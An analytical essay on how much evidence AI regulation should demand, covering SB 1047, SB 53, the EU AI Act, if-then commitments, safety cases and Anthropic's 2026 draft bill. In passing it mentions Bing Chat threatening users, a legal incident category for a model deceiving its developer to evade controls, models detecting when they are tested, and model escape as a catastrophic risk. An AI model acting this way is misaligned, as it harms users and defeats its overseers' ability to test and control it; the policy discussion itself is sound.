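Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the risks were "well-documented", citing statements by AI developers and by experts who had tested their models. This didn't fully answer Lofgren's objection, because evidence of a risk doesn't show that harm has occurred. His reply about the missing tests was better. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear, and his bill would have made developers do the testing. Lofgren still had a point about liability,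 because a developer could not have known in advance which tests a court would consider adequate.

Other opponents came closer to asking lawmakers to wait for harm. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Laws against misuse mostly apply after someone has misused a model, although police can also arrest people for attempts.

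Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected waiting for documented harm, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define this phrase, but it presumably means measuring how models' abilities are growing and projecting the trend. A legislature could use such an analysis to justify a restriction before anyone was hurt.

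Much of Newsom's complaint was about the bill's scope. The bill selected models by cost, so it would have applied strict standards to an expensive model that did basic tasks and ignored a cheap one that might prove just as dangerous. The danger from cheap models was itself a conjecture. It was also a reason to cover more models, though Newsom feared that a bill that omitted them would give the public a false sense of security.

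Casper and colleagues quote Newsom and members of Congress as opposing the bill because nobody had observed the risks it addressed. That description fits Lofgren, who welcomed the veto and again asked for "empirical data" in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). It is less fair to Newsom, who objected to the quality of the forecast rather than to forecasting itself.

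### "Highly committal policy"

Five days before the veto, seventeen academics called for more research in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

They wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, without requiring documented harm first, and they expected much riskier models in the near future. They also proposed a blueprint that would match policy responses to conditions, which might be "specific demonstrated harms" or "specific model capabilities". Their standard of proof rises with the severity of the policy, as it does under the threshold formula.

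But they did not define "highly committal" or specify how high the standard should be. SB 1047 fell somewhere between a licence to train a model, which is surely highly committal, and a duty to register one, which surely isn't. An opponent of almost any bill could therefore quote their sentence against it. Transformer suspected that many people who called for evidence-based policy meant that lawmakers should do nothing about catastrophic risks until somebody learned more. Casper and colleagues call the group's proposed milestones "unworkably vague" and argue that existing reports already meet some of them.

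### Marginal risk

Bommasani and his co-authors wanted researchers to study AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this a condition for new law. He had campaigned against SB 1047, and Fortune (2024) quotes him acknowledging, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". His *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) argued that lawmakers should go beyond existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI".

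Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, because a restriction on AI can prevent only the harm that AI adds. If fraudsters using AI steal $10 billion and would have stolen $9 billion without it, even a perfect safeguard against AI would prevent only $1 billion of theft. Who has to measure marginal risk, and how well, are separate questions. Casado's rule in effect puts the burden of proof on the state, although AI companies hold much of the data. The word "understand" in his rule could also mean anything from a rough estimate to near certainty.

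His definition is also narrower than the academics'. He describes marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". Fraud isn't a new class of risk, so a model that doubled the amount of fraud might add no marginal risk under his definition.

Casado's evidence that AI is safe is largely an absence of recorded harm. He points out that some people thought GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release, and that companies have since released far more powerful models with little effect on security. This is fair evidence about GPT-2, since many people used such models for years and security researchers were looking for harm. He adds that nobody has found a meaningful case of deepfakes skewing the 2024 presidential election, but this is weaker evidence because persuasion is hard to trace.

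The choice of comparison can also hide a growing danger. Suppose each new model makes a successful attack 10 per cent more likely than the model before it. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten releases a successful attack would be about 2.6 times as likely as at the start (1.1^10). A regulator who wants to see the total increase has to compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2022.

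### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues object that the evidence about AI is skewed, so a government that relies on it will neglect some dangers. The evidence is skewed partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining the cause.

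Another cause is that some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group and check that it doesn't. Subtler associations that still affect how the model describes people are much harder to detect. Even tests meant to measure safety can mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study that found many of these tests mostly measured a model's general ability.

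They also think commercial ties affect which evidence researchers produce and how people interpret it. By their count, five of the seventeen academics who called for a high evidentiary standard had for-profit affiliations that the article didn't disclose, including a senior research post at Meta. The article should have disclosed these ties, but the omission doesn't make its argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

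"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI's risks, including registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. According to the paper, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

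Most of the measures require companies to write things down. Without that requirement, an engineer's email about a danger may help the other side in a lawsuit, so lawyers advise companies not to put such warnings in writing. This is a version of the strategic ignorance that Wagner described among chemical makers. If every developer had to produce a risk assessment, a court could compare one company's precautions with another's.

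Casper and colleagues consider the objection that fifteen duties would be too burdensome. They reply that paperwork is a much lighter burden than a ban, and that the largest developers have already promised to take the most expensive steps, such as risk assessments. This is convincing for companies that spend billions on AI but less so for small firms, so a rule would need a size threshold. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost or computing power for this purpose, even though these are poor measures of danger. A company wrongly covered by a registration rule would only have to fill in some unnecessary forms.

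The other objection is that disclosure would lead to harsher rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but only if the new information persuades policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is mostly right, but it assumes that policymakers will read the information correctly. A company that runs and reports many tests could look more dangerous than one that runs few, as happens with raw counts of AI incidents. Reporting rules should therefore also require developers to disclose how many tests they ran.

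A procedural rule can also act as a substantive limit. If a law required an outside assessment before every release and only three firms were qualified to do one, developers might wait months. Such a rule would need more evidence to justify it than a duty to register would.

### The evidence dilemma

By 2025 the two camps had moved closer together. After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of academics co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the call for a high evidentiary standard. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended disclosure, outside assessments and incident reporting.

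Bommasani took a similar position in an interview with Stanford HAI about a follow-up article, saying that policy can speed up the production of evidence so that governments are not "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The article recommended that governments protect outside researchers who test models in good faith and require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices. Casper and colleagues had asked for similar measures.

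Governments still faced the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and his co-writers described in 2026. If they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work or aren't needed, but if they wait for better evidence, people may be hurt in the meantime. Rules that produce evidence avoid much of this dilemma because they impose little burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary. They don't settle what a government should do when the evidence arrives, and several proposals try to decide that in advance.

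| Proposal | Who must show what | How strong the evidence must be | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting (SB 53, EU AI Act) | The developer reports certain events | The event fits a legal definition | The government is informed |
| If-then commitments | The developer tests for a dangerous ability | Set by the developer | Stronger safeguards or a delay |
| Safety cases | The developer argues that the system is safe enough | Enough to convince a reviewer | Training or release may go ahead |
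| Superintelligence prohibition | Its supporters show it can be built safely | Broad scientific consensus | The ban could end, given public support |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government shows an imminent, very large risk | Enough to persuade a federal judge | The judge may suspend the model |

### Incident reporting

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that left out the liability rules. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill required large developers to publish safety policies and report security incidents within 15 days, among other things. New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

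Nobody has to prove that AI is dangerous before these duties apply, but SB 53's rules for reporting incidents still rely mostly on documented harm. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require an injury, a death or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A near miss without such deception may therefore not have to be reported. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only under the fourth definition, if at all.

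The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include events that lead only indirectly to death, serious damage to health or serious disruption of infrastructure. The requirement therefore covers more harms than SB 53, but it too applies to harms that have occurred. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the incident, and also covers serious security breaches.

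Critics think these laws require too little. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, called transparency alone "not sufficient" and wanted outside evaluators to examine developers' claims. It also proposed requiring developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been injured, so the rules would cover one important kind of near miss.

### If-then commitments

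In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, then the developer will not release it, or will not continue training it, without certain safeguards. Sixteen companies made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The safeguards that AI companies added against biological weapons in 2025 followed from such promises.

The main attraction of a conditional commitment is that people can agree to it without agreeing on a forecast. One person may think that within a year a model will be able to guide a beginner through making a virus, and another that no model ever will. Both can accept a rule that applies only if a test shows this ability, since the sceptic expects the rule never to take effect. Bommasani and his co-authors made the same argument for their blueprint.

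A voluntary arrangement has a weakness, because the company that profits from a release also chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. The company can even change its promise, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it added a provision that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law could fix the thresholds and have outsiders run the tests, but the tests would still need to be more sensitive than the novices' trial.

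Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a stricter proposal, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. This would shift the burden of producing evidence to developers, much as REACH shifts it to companies for most chemicals. Congress has not passed the bill.

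### Safety cases

A safety-case rule would require a developer to convince a reviewer, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use before going ahead. Like drug approval, this puts the entire burden of proof on the developer. British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues described in 2024 how a developer might argue that an AI model won't cause a catastrophe. The developer might show that the model is too weak to cause one, that security measures would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Weakness is the easiest to show, but that argument stops working as models improve. Trustworthiness is much harder to show, partly because models can often detect when someone is testing them.

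A safety case is even harder to make before training, because the model doesn't exist yet and the developer has to predict its abilities from smaller models. A regulator who required tests of the model itself would never allow anyone to train it. The same problem arose with first trials in the cloning debate, and the solution is similar. The regulator could accept evidence from smaller models and approve training in stages, with tests between them.

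Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and had let that record replace the analysis they were supposed to do.

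No government is known to require a full safety case for AI. The EU's code of practice comes closest, since companies that sign it agree to explain, before releasing a model, why they consider its most serious risks acceptable.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks. Hinton, Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

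This is the most demanding of the five standards. Drug companies have to convince one agency, but under this standard a substantial minority of sceptical scientists could keep the ban in force. Scientists disagree so widely about AI risk that a consensus may be decades away. The demand for public support isn't a standard of evidence, and people could withhold their support for reasons like those Kass gave against cloning.

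Supporters can reply that a mistake might be impossible to undo and that people could still develop less powerful AI in the meantime. The second point matters because Gardiner's conditions for giving priority to avoiding the worst outcome are met only if people give up relatively little by doing so. Never building superintelligence might mean giving up a great deal, such as cures for many diseases, unless narrower systems could find those cures too.

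The signatories also didn't specify what evidence would be enough. Researchers can't test a superintelligent system before it exists, so the consensus would have to rest on theory and on tests of weaker systems. No government has adopted the ban, but one that did would need to specify which findings were sufficient.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on the most advanced models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce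 Department could ask for a suspension, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

Anthropic's draft bill refers to a risk, so 50 people would not have to die before a model could be halted, although the title of Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* might suggest otherwise. The distinction matters because no recently disclosed incident has caused damage on this scale, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The evidence would probably come from outside evaluators, who would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

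The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the number of deaths. In its June framework, Anthropic had suggested that an agency might act when an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without requiring the harm to be close. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, but that the work would take a year. The risk is significant, but a judge might not consider it imminent. The published accounts of the draft don't mention how sure the judge would have to be, or a sliding scale like Judge Wright's in the leaded petrol case, which required a lower probability for graver harms.

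Critics disagree about whether Anthropic's draft AI bill is weak or worse than no bill. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes both and objects mainly that the draft would override important state laws while giving the federal government little power to enforce its own. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a response from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

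One argument for making the government persuade a judge is that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse an emergency power to shut down its models, as Bullock points out. The worry has some basis. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to get approval before foreigners could use two of its models. *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes this as unprecedented. Access to the models stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). But Anthropic has an interest in a law that makes its products hard to suspend, and a judge could check the government's evidence just as well under a lower threshold.

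Other developers have proposed weaker limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June plan could not block a release. In early November 2026, Anthropic's bill was still a private draft and one of several competing proposals.

### Three harms

How well these standards work depends on the kind of harm. Three invented cases test them where documented harm is least useful.

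In the late case, children who talk to a chatbot for hours a day are more likely to suffer severe depression ten years later. In the untraced case, criminals use a model downloaded to their own computers to break into hospitals, and investigators mistakenly attribute the attacks to skilled human hackers. In the irreversible case, a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that can guide a beginner through making a contagious virus.

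| Standard | Late harm | Untraced harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | No | No | Only if a near miss gives warning |
| If-then commitments | No | Yes, if hacking ability is a trigger | Yes, if the test detects the ability |
| Safety cases | Partly | Yes, if reviewers consider misuse | Yes, if reviewers are competent |
| Superintelligence prohibition | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
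| Anthropic's draft bill | No | Only if the damage is large and imminent | Perhaps, before publication |

Incident reporting works poorly because someone has to notice an incident and connect it to AI. In the hospital case, the developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it has nothing to report. A report made after the virus had injured someone would come too late, although an earlier report about a similar model might have warned the developer.

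If-then commitments and safety cases avoid the attribution problem because they depend on what a model can do. A test showing that a model can break into a hospital's network is enough to trigger safeguards, even if nobody traces a real attack to that model. But the developer has to run the test before publishing the weights. A reviewer also has to weigh the model's usefulness to defenders such as Hugging Face.

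The draft bill could stop the virus model if an evaluator examined it in time and a judge accepted that the danger was imminent. After publication, a judge could order the developer to stop distributing the weights, but the order would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The hospital attacks might never qualify, because if each cost $5 million, it would take more than 200 to pass $1 billion, and the department would have to show that all of them were imminent.

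None of the five standards deals well with the depressed teenagers. A regulator who demanded a safety case could ask for evidence about long-term use, but collecting ten years of data would take ten years. Drug regulators partly solve the same problem by approving some drugs after shorter trials and requiring the makers to keep studying patients. An AI regulator could let a company offer its chatbot to children on condition that, with families' consent, it gave health researchers enough data to compare heavy users with similar children who rarely used it. The researchers might see early signs, such as worse sleep or more time alone, several years before depression appeared.
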